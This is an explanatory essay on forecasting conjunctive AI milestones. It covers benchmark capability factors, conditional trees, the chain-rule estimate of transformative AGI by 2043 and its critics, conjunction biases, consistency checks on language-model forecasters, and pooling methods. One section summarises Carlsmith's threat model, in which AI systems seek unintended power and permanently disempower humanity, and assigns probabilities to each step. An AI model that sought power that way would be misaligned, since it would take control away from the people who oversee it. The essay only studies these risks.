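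Most studies find one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, attributed 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests to a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79.4% for the 96 model configurations on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the share is typically 40% to 60% for people taking cognitive tests. The methods differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

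The Epoch Capabilities Index summarises this pattern in one number per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates it with a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method rates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale, using the values that best fit the models' known benchmark scores. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

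The index is a shared-factor model in which w is an AI model's capability. If w determined every score exactly, each pass mark would correspond to a value of w, and a model that passed the hardest test would pass all the others. The joint probability would then equal the marginal probability of the hardest component, which is the upper Fréchet bound.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the main dimension in real benchmark scores captures only about half the variation. A second dimension, on the border of statistical significance, separates out models that are good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models still did better at software engineering than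 their general index predicted, but their shortfall in mathematics was smaller than before, at no more than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The number of factors also depends on the models, the tests and the statistical rule for deciding which factors to keep. Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Krakauer found that the main component's share fell to 64% among models released from September 2024, when systems trained to reason at length began to appear. This may reflect growing specialisation, but the figure is based on only four models.

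Zhu tested how much a single number leaves out by predicting models' scores on four benchmarks of paid or agent-style work, each time excluding the benchmark being predicted from the calculation. An average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors kept their advantage with the methods that predicted best, but did worse than the average with another family of methods. The scores do seem to have more than one dimension, but the extra ones add little on this leaderboard.

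These findings are compatible with GPT-5's very uneven scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, because correlation measures whether the same models do well on two tests, not whether their scores are equally high on both. If every model lacks an ability, scores for that ability don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything and factor analysis can't detect it. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both got zero for storing memories. The benchmarks also consist almost entirely of tasks on a computer. One-factor results are therefore least informative about the abilities most likely to delay a milestone, such as lasting memory and robotics.

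### Correlation across models and correlation across futures

Much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. It warns that almost any test will put models released many years apart in the same order. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor.

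Researchers can remove the time trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date. When Krakauer did this for five benchmarks and 19 models, the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's estimate of the main factor's share, on a different measure, fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no fall. So models that score higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on others.

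Even the adjusted figures only describe differences between existing models. To calculate a joint probability, a forecaster needs to know whether success on one component would make success on another more likely in the future. Two invented cases show how much these things can differ.

If scores on two tests both rise by ten points a year, apart from small, unrelated deviations, they will be almost perfectly correlated over a decade of models. But a forecaster who already knows the trend is unsure only about the deviations, and so should treat the two scores as independent when calculating the joint probability.

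In the second case, laboratories specialise, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated across this year's models. But progress on both requires ever larger computing budgets, so both will stall if investment collapses. The forecaster's uncertainty about the two components is therefore strongly correlated.

Only the second kind of correlation, across possible futures, enters the calculation directly. Past forecasts would be better evidence of it than benchmark tables, because they can show whether AI that exceeded expectations on one test also exceeded them on others. We shouldn't assume that it did, since the record score for *Montezuma's Revenge* fell far short of forecasts while language models improved enormously.

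Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because their customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claude's uneven strengths slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data possibly stronger evidence.

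In a deep world, the joint probability of a conjunctive milestone should be close to the probability of its hardest component. In a contingent world, the components require separate work, but they are still linked because all of that work depends on continued investment. That link is weak for tests that no customer cares about, and AI milestones include several such tests.

### Asking forecasters about dependence

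Benchmark data can't supply the dependence between components, so it has to come from forecasters. Specifying it completely is a lot of work. Four yes-or-no components have 16 possible combinations, so a forecaster must supply 15 probabilities, and the sixteenth follows because they sum to 1. Ten components would require 1,023 probabilities.

The chain rule needs only one number per component, but the later numbers are hard to estimate. The tenth is the chance of one event given that nine others have already happened. A shared-factor model is often easier, though it needs more numbers. The two-world table needed nine, one for the chance of fast progress and eight for the components, and a table with ten components would need 21. The model works best if the worlds are defined by something people can check, such as whether spending on the largest training runs doubles by 2028.

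Conditional answers also expose inconsistencies, because for any two events A and B:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

In the example, AI has an 80% chance of passing the conversation test and a 50% chance of passing the robotics task. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of passing the robotics task is 57% if AI passes the conversation test. That chance must then be 22% if AI fails the conversation test. A forecaster who would give 40% in that case needs to change at least one of the numbers.

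In a conditional forecast, one event can change the probability of another without causing it. Passing an exam doesn't help a robot tighten a screw, but it can still raise a forecaster's estimate of the robot's chance of success, because it suggests that AI is progressing quickly. If a company trained a model on the exam's answers, the pass would be much weaker evidence. Forecasters who imagine different reasons for the same pass can therefore give different conditional probabilities without disagreeing about robotics.

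Conditional questions can also show where two forecasters disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taking another forecaster's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. If the result is close to the other forecaster's, the disagreement was probably about which events to consider; otherwise, they disagree about the probabilities.

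### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to collect conditional forecasts. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that lead to a final outcome, in which each link shows how much one event changes the probability of the next. In the paper's made-up medical example, learning that a person is vaccinated halves the chance of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5.

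The final outcome in the study was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. Extinction could happen without any of the events in such a tree, so they are not components of it. But with both trees and conjunctive milestones, forecasters have to judge how much one event should change their estimate of another's probability.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and asked which earlier events would change their estimate of the risk. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one, and the researchers used these and other ratings to draw up a shortlist. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would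 be if that event happened. Eleven experts also answered some of the questions.

The survey software checked that each forecaster's answers were logically possible and prompted the forecaster to revise them if they weren't. For example, if someone puts extinction at 1% and an event at 50%, the chance of extinction given that event can't exceed 2%.

The study ranked questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of the final outcome. This depends on both the size of the change and the chance of the event, so a question about an alarming but almost impossible event gets a low value.

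Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). Across all resolution dates, nine of the 13 interview questions compared were more informative than all ten popular ones. The most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and be met with an ineffectual response. Learning the answer would remove an expected 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.27% for a well-known bet on the Turing test and 0.14% for a question on human–machine intelligence parity. The superforecasters evidently didn't expect the results of capability milestones to change their minds much about extinction, either because they thought the link was weak or because they were already fairly sure of the results.

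The comparison favours the interview questions, because the interviewers asked for events that bear on extinction, while forecasting sites host questions that people find interesting for many reasons. The superforecasters who made the final ratings also helped choose the shortlist. There were only eight of them, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%, and they disagreed widely about which questions were informative. The nine-fold difference is therefore weak evidence about forecasters in general.

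For four of the highest-scoring questions, McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters to judge all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. This comes closest to what is needed to forecast a conjunctive milestone, because it captures how all four events relate to one another, not just how each pair does. The task was so demanding that the researchers didn't ask the experts to do it.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened a simpler version to the public, with the extinction question, four indicator questions and four conditional pairs linking them. The series runs until 2100, but McCaslin and colleagues propose checking earlier, once the first questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their views as much as they had predicted.

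## Multiplying a chain of steps, and how people misjudge conjunctions

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses the chain rule to multiply the probabilities of ten steps and gets 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had trained in semiconductor physics. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, and it started a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether multiplying steps is a sensible way to estimate a probability.

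### Ten steps to 0.4%

The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically or strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and take human cost to be $25 an hour. This is much stricter than Karnofsky's "transformative AI", which any one of several kinds of AI would satisfy. An AI that could do every task at $1,000 an hour would not count, and neither would a cheap one that could only do office work. Sanders thinks AGI in a looser sense is far more likely by 2043.

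Each percentage in the table's middle column is the chance that a step succeeds in time, given that all the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Get the running cost of one human equivalent below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
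| Massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| Avoid a delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The delay caused by AI could come about if an expensive superintelligent system warned people to slow down.

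None of the ten numbers looks extreme, and seven are 60% or higher. The product is so low because it multiplies ten of them. Their geometric mean is about 58%, and the next table shows how much the product depends on that average.

| Geometric mean of the ten steps | Product |
|---|---|
| 57.6% | 0.4% |
| 70.4% | 3% |
| 79.4% | 10% |
| 93.3% | 50% |

Adding ten percentage points to every step, up to a maximum of 100%, would raise the product to 2.3%, nearly six times as high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to put in their own figures, and they predict that few will get above 10%. They admit that almost any list of ten probabilities would have this effect, and that their result is much lower than their own intuitive estimate.

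Some steps lower the estimate much more than others. If nothing could derail progress, the last five steps would drop out, but the estimate would still be only 1.1%. If instead the running cost were certain to fall far enough, the estimate would be 2.5%. If fast learning were certain as well, it would be only 6.2%.

The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at every task, a 10% chance by 2027. Their probability for HLMI by 2043 must be at least that high, which is at least 25 times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. The targets differ, because HLMI only has to be feasible, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

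### Steps that may not be necessary

The product is the chance that all ten steps succeed. That equals the chance of transformative AGI only if transformative AGI requires all ten. The Metaculus questions list the components in their definitions, so all of them are required. The contest's definition lists no steps, and the ten steps come from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's view of how such an AI would have to arise.

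The robot step was an obvious one to drop from the chain. A commenter suggested that an AGI could hire people to do physical work. Sanders replied that this would not meet the definition, since it would be odd to call all work automated when "the CEO is an AGI" but everyone else still has a job. He added, correctly, that the estimate would stay below 1% without the robot step (it would be 0.67%).

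Another commenter pointed out that the contest's organisers were really interested in whether AI might threaten humanity's existence. An AI could do that while costing more than $25 an hour and having no robots. Dropping those two steps gives a probability of 4%, and also dropping the steps for chips and power gives 9%. This is a reasonable argument for asking a different question, but it doesn't show that the original answer is wrong.

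The step about chips and power is harder to justify under the definition, which requires AI that *can* do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost. Enough chips to run a whole economy are needed only if AGI *does* most human work, which is how the paper's summary describes it. A chip shortage would still matter under the definition because it would raise the price of running an AGI, but then this step overlaps with the step about cost.

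Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, had a more general objection. He thought the ten steps treated as separate hurdles what are really quantities that can make up for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, for example, and a cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that a sum of five bell-curved quantities will be above its average. If the quantities are independent, the chance that every one of them is above its own average is:

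(1/2)^5 = 3.1%

But the chance that their *sum* is above its average is 50%, because a high value for one can offset a low value for another. In test-scoring terms, Christiano was saying that transformative AGI has a compensatory score and that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had applied an "all" rule to it.

Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, not unconditional ones. Christiano answered that this made no difference to the objection, and he was right. Conditioning changes the numbers, but their product is still the chance that every quantity meets its own threshold. Sanders had a better answer about chips. He and Allyn-Feuer had averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs, so their figures already allow for some futures in which efficient algorithms make up for scarce chips. The objection therefore applies less to the paper than to the method in general.

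### Routes that the ten steps leave out

Five of the steps are events that could delay AGI, and none is an event that could speed it up. Christiano thought it would make sense to list both. A war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips, but it might also start a race in which governments spend without limit. One commenter guessed a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 *more* likely.

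Another commenter worked out what symmetry would do to the answer. He kept the estimate that AI has a 1% chance of being on track if nothing extreme happens, and a 38% chance of then avoiding all five derailments. He added three events that could put AI back on track: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligence, and an investment boom. He gave each a 5% chance, so the chance of at least one was:

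1 − 0.95^3 = 14%

The chance of transformative AGI then became:

0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 14.2%

That is over 30 times the original answer, and nearly all of it comes from the three new events. The 5% figures are guesses, and the commenter conceded a good reason to lower them. One lucky event may not be enough if AI would otherwise miss the deadline by decades, whereas a short delay is enough to make it miss a deadline it would barely have met. But even at 1% each, the answer is about 3%. The reply from the paper's side was that including such events was "very reasonable" and would give much higher numbers.

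The most important of these routes is AI that speeds up AI research, which both Christiano and Sanders identified as the centre of their disagreement. Sanders expected only a modest effect at first. He argued that if AI did half the work at a company with 400 staff, the company would get the output of 800 people, which would be useful but not revolutionary. Companies could already hire many more clever people and choose not to, so he thought the limits were money and chips. A commenter replied that an AGI that cost as much as a human would be a much better bargain, because it could work around the clock and its owner could copy it.

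### Whether the probabilities are really conditional

Even if every step is necessary, the product is correct only if each probability takes into account what we could infer from the success of the earlier steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to do this. For instance, their 46% for chips and power is much higher than the figure they would give without assuming that the earlier steps succeed, because they expect a world with most of the ingredients of AGI to build factories unusually fast.

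The war step shows how difficult this is. Much of the analysis concerns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made the chips for the leading AI systems. A commenter objected that the earlier steps already assume a massive expansion of chip production, so Taiwan should matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that their odds might depend too much on where the factories are today.

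The same commenter also noticed a problem with timing. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, then when they do succeed, they probably finish just before the deadline, leaving hardly any time for a war or a pandemic to derail them afterwards. Sanders replied that the derailments come before success. The first five steps give the chance of success if nothing derails progress, and the last five give the chance that no derailment happens.

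This reading makes the multiplication coherent. It also makes the Taiwan estimate easier to defend, since an invasion could happen before the new factories exist. But it is hard to apply, because the forecaster has to imagine a world on course to reach AGI by 2043, decide how far along it is in each year, and then judge how much damage a war in that year would do.

Some disputes about conditioning hardly affect the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe depression at about 10% over 20 years and the chance that one derails AGI at 5%, which implies that half of such depressions would derail it. A commenter put that share nearer one in ten, because AI research had not visibly slowed after earlier financial crises. Using the commenter's figure raises the final estimate from 0.40% to 0.42%.

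Doubts that affect all the steps at once matter far more. Sanders defended the 0.4% against the charge of overconfidence by pointing out that the individual forecasts are quite uncertain, ranging from 16% to 95%. That defence works only if the later figures rise enough as the earlier steps succeed. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster can't tell whether they are too gloomy about AI in general. They give even odds to two views: either each of ten steps has a 40% chance, or each has a 76% chance. The average is 58%, and multiplying ten of those gives about 0.4%. The correct answer is:

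(0.40^10 + 0.76^10) / 2 = 3.2%

The chance that all ten steps succeed is more than seven times the product of their separate probabilities, because each success makes the optimistic view more likely. The first step has a 58% chance, the second has 64% given the first, and the tenth has almost 76% given the other nine. A forecaster who used 58% for every step would badly underestimate the chance of completing all ten, even though 58% is right for each step taken alone.

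### What has happened since 2023

The 16% for running costs was the lowest of the ten figures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 arithmetic operations a second. They used this estimate, with wide margins on either side, as a guide to what an early AGI would need. On that basis, the cost of computation would have to fall about a hundred-thousandfold.

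Christiano tested this against self-driving cars, which he thought ran on about 10^14 operations a second. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, the brain-based estimate for driving would be at least 10^19, or 100,000 times what the cars had. Sanders found the argument excellent but was reluctant to change his mind, because the cars of 2023 were still much worse than people on unfamiliar roads and in unusual situations. He said that cutting the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of this step. Even raising that probability to 36% would bring the final answer only to 0.9%.

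Language models have since strengthened Christiano's case. For example, a model that uses 100 billion weights per word fragment and produces 100 fragments a second needs about 2 × 10^13 operations a second. That is one five-millionth of the lower figure for the brain, yet models no larger than this now write working software.

Prices support the same conclusion. When GPT-4 launched in March 2023, it cost $60 per million output tokens (word fragments), so $25 bought about 300,000 words. When GPT-5 launched in 2025, it cost $10 per million, so the same money bought almost two million words from a much better model. But the step covers nearly all human work, and the newest abilities can still be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 for 55 games, or over $300 a game. That would pay a person $25 an hour for 12 hours per game, far longer than people need for small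 grid puzzles.

For the step about fast learning, Sanders relied heavily on the slow progress of self-driving cars. They need real roads and human supervision, so a company can't run a million copies overnight as it can with a board game. In 2023 he wrote that robotaxis in wide use across the United States by 2030, but still rare elsewhere, would match his expectations, while cars that quickly learned to drive in new countries would be a strong sign that he had been too pessimistic.

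So far, events fit the first description better. Cruise, whose driverless cars he was then using in San Francisco, lost its funding from General Motors in December 2024, while its rival Waymo has expanded city by city. Astra, on the other hand, can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in about as many moves as a person. But it does so in a simulation, where mistakes do no harm, and Sanders's doubts were about tasks such as teaching children to swim.

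METR judged that AI had probably caused most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, which supports Christiano on the automation of AI research. So the probabilities for the steps about algorithms, learning and cost now look too low, while there is much less evidence about robots or the five derailments. Raising the first three steps to 80% each, for example, would bring the overall probability to about 5%.

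### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several critics called the paper an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, coined the term for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying these to get a tiny probability for the outcome.

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage, Silver put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. His win alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but 50% was too low for the sixth stage, because a candidate who had survived the first five would have been the favourite to survive it.

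Yudkowsky blamed three habits. People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding, they forget that an outcome can come about in other ways, and they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. If ten stages should each get 98% and a forecaster gives each 90%, the last habit alone lowers the product from 82% to 35%.

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities can't be a fallacy if the stages are necessary and the probabilities are right. Businesses often do this to estimate how many visitors to a website will look at a product, put it in the basket and pay. Their estimates tend to be good because they have measured each stage on thousands of earlier visitors, but nobody has such data on the invention of AGI.

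Some outcomes also really are conjunctive, including the two Metaculus milestones, and a forecaster who ignores this will be too optimistic. Forgetting other routes to such a milestone can't do any harm when listing its components, because the definition requires all of them. It can still cause errors *within* a component. For instance, a forecaster might treat a new robot design as necessary for assembling the model car when better software might be enough.

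Naming the fallacy also doesn't show which probability is wrong. Sanders thanked the critic who raised the Taiwan problem for pointing to actual stages instead of "hand-waving the multiple stage fallacy". Someone can also use the trick in reverse to make an event look likely, by listing ten separate ways it might happen and giving each a 10% chance. If the ways are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%.

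### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation.

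| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek unintended power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
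| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Small increases in the probabilities of his six premises could have doubled the estimate, since their geometric mean only has to rise from 61% to 68%.

Open Philanthropy also published reviews of the report, in which the reviewers gave their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at about 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at more than 77%. The second figure is almost four million times the first, so the two must disagree widely on at least some of the premises. If each man had given all six premises the same probability, it would have been about 8% for Thorstad and about 96% for Soares.

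Soares thought Carlsmith's numbers were an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, because he saw the premises as so closely linked that someone who accepts the early ones should be nearly certain of the later ones. Carlsmith had warned in the report that splitting an argument into many premises can bias the final estimate downwards. But the separate premises also let reviewers see where they disagreed, which a single number could not. Two people whose overall estimates are 1% and 50% may agree about when advanced systems will arrive and differ only about how hard it is to make them safe.

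### How people judge "and" and "or"

Yudkowsky complains that people who multiply probabilities get answers that are too low, whereas psychologists have mostly found that people who don't multiply get answers that are too high.

Maya Bar-Hillel tested this with bets in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973). People chose which of two events to bet on, from a set that included these three:

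| Event | True chance |
|---|---|
| Drawing a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time | 48% |
| Drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the one red in seven tries. Both times they picked the less likely event. The usual explanation is that they start from the chance of one draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust far enough, so they overestimate conjunctions and underestimate disjunctions. The true chances in each comparison were only two percentage points apart, so the mistakes were small, but they were consistently in one direction. A forecaster who thinks an AI will "probably" pass each of seven tests may likewise overestimate the chance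 that it passes all seven.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that adding a condition can make an event seem *more* likely, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

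They also asked 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. Adding the invasion made the scenario more believable by giving a reason for the suspension, even though it also made the scenario more specific.

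This effect depends partly on the wording. In a question about heart attacks, Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when people estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description instead of what percentage did. Picturing a group makes it easier to see that one set lies inside another. A forecaster can do the same by imagining 100 futures and estimating how many include each event.

Splitting an event into alternatives can also raise people's estimates of its probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler had Stanford students estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had various causes. The average for "natural causes" was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. These are the same deaths, but naming the diseases brought more of them to mind. This is called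 the unpacking effect, and it may be one reason AI Impacts got such different dates for tasks and occupations.

People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. People gave the "all other problems" branch about 8%. When the researchers removed several major branches, that figure should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14%. Someone who reads a list of ten steps to AGI will probably make a similar mistake and give too little weight to routes that aren't on it.

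### Why the errors push in different directions

Whether a forecast of a conjunctive milestone comes out too high or too low depends on how the forecaster got it.

| How the forecaster gets the number | Likely mistake | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a typical component and adjusts | Allows too little for the number of components | Too high |
| Imagines a detailed story that ends in success | Takes a convincing story for a probable one | Too high |
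| Lists many ways to fail and adds up their chances | Gives the list more weight than "failure" as a whole | Too low |
| Multiplies many steps | Avoids high probabilities and conditions too little | Too low |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may have made both of the last two mistakes. Their last five steps divide "something goes badly wrong" into regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions, and they give these a combined 62% chance of derailing AGI. One commenter proposed a single category for all delays, partly because the world wars and the Great Depression were connected. Sanders answered that a forecaster would still have to look up the rates of wars and pandemics to estimate that category's probability. The unpacking effect suggests that a single question would have produced a lower estimate of derailment, though not necessarily a more accurate one, since people who aren't reminded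 of pandemics may forget about them.

### Does splitting a question improve accuracy?

The best evidence in favour of multiplying estimates concerns quantities, such as how many cigarettes a country smokes in a year. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong, in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Some people guessed the answer directly, and others estimated parts and multiplied them. Multiplying helped when the answer was a very large number that people knew little about. For other problems, it often made the estimates worse.

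These results may not carry over to probabilities, because a probability can't be wrong by a factor of a million, as a guess about cigarettes can, unless it is close to 0% or 100%. In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion and colleagues asked people for uncertainty ranges as well as best guesses, and found that decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration, meaning how well people's stated confidence matched how often they were right.

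Nobody can yet run such a test on forecasts of transformative AGI by 2043. The available evidence gives no reason to trust a product of ten guesses more than a direct estimate by the same person, but it also gives no reason to ignore the product, because direct estimates have faults too. A forecaster whose direct estimate is 10% and whose product is 0.4% has contradictory beliefs and should look for the step that causes the contradiction. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found such a contradiction and decided to change their direct estimate rather than the product.

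### Checking AI forecasters for contradictions

Language models now make forecasts too, and testers can check those forecasts for contradictions on a much larger scale. This is useful because testers can find a contradiction between two forecasts right away, without waiting until 2030 to see whether a forecast for that year was correct.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues built a system to check whether a language model's forecasts are logically consistent. It combines forecasting questions into logically related ones, then asks the model each original and combined question separately. Some checks test whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Others cover "and", "or" and conditional questions, including the chain rule for two events.

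To measure how bad a contradiction is, Paleka and colleagues calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives AI a 70% chance of passing an exam, an 80% chance of passing a conversation test, and a 40% chance of passing both. The first two figures imply at least a 50% chance of passing both, so the third is too low. A trader sells the model a contract on the exam for 70 cents and one on the conversation test for 80 cents, and buys a contract on both for 40 cents, which leaves the trader with $1.10. Each contract pays $1 if AI passes what it covers. If AI passes both tests, the trader pays out $2 and collects $1. If it passes only one, the trader pays $1, and if it passes neither, the trader pays nothing. The trader makes at least 10 cents in every case.

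Models whose forecasts were more consistent with each other also tended to be more accurate once the questions resolved. This makes consistency checks useful for long-range questions, which have no results to score yet. The checks also avoid a problem described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025). Researchers often test models on past events to save time, but information about the outcome can leak in through training data or search results and make a model look better than it is. Contradictory forecasts are still an error even if the model has seen the answer.

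A model can pass all these checks and still be badly wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten probabilities multiply to exactly the answer they give, so no trader could make a guaranteed profit from them. Critics complained that some steps were unnecessary and that the probabilities were too low, and a consistency check can't detect either fault.

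## Combining forecasts from experts, platforms and markets

The date or percentage that people quote for AGI usually comes from pooling, which combines several people's probabilities into one. The pooled forecast can be contradictory even when each forecaster is consistent, and different pooling methods can give very different answers from the same opinions.

### Four ways to pool a probability

Suppose m forecasters give an event the probabilities p1 to pm. The simplest methods are to take the mean or the median. A third method uses odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 75%, for example, is odds of 3. The method takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back to a probability:

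O = (p1/(1 − p1) × … × pm/(1 − pm))^(1/m)

pooled probability = O/(1 + O)

The fourth method, extremising, pushes a pooled forecast away from 50% by raising the odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

extremised probability = O^a/(1 + O^a)

The table applies all four to invented forecasts from five people. In the last column, the most sceptical person says 0.01% instead of 5%.

| Method (illustration) | 5%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 90% | 0.01%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 90% |
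|---|---|---|
| Mean | 37% | 36% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 34% | 13% |
| The same, extremised with a = 1.5 | 27% | 5% |

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%, for example, would lower it far more. This sensitivity is an advantage if the sceptic knows something other forecasters don't, and a drawback if the sceptic entered a tiny number without much thought.

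Extremising makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50% and each learns a separate fact that triples the odds. Both now forecast 75%, so their mean is also 75%. But someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds by nine and forecast 90%, which is what extremising with a = 2 gives. If both people had learned the same fact, 75% would be right and extremising would be a mistake.

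The Good Judgment Project, which won a US intelligence forecasting tournament in the early 2010s, extremised its forecasts and could use resolved questions to choose how far. Nobody can do that for AGI because the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against, as Sarma and colleagues point out. AGI forecasters also read mostly the same benchmark results and company announcements, so the case for extremising their forecasts is weak.

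### Pooling dates

When the question asks for a date, each forecaster i has a curve Fi(t), the probability that the event happens by time t. AI Impacts and Metaculus both average these curves:

F(t) = w1F1(t) + w2F2(t) + … + wmFm(t)

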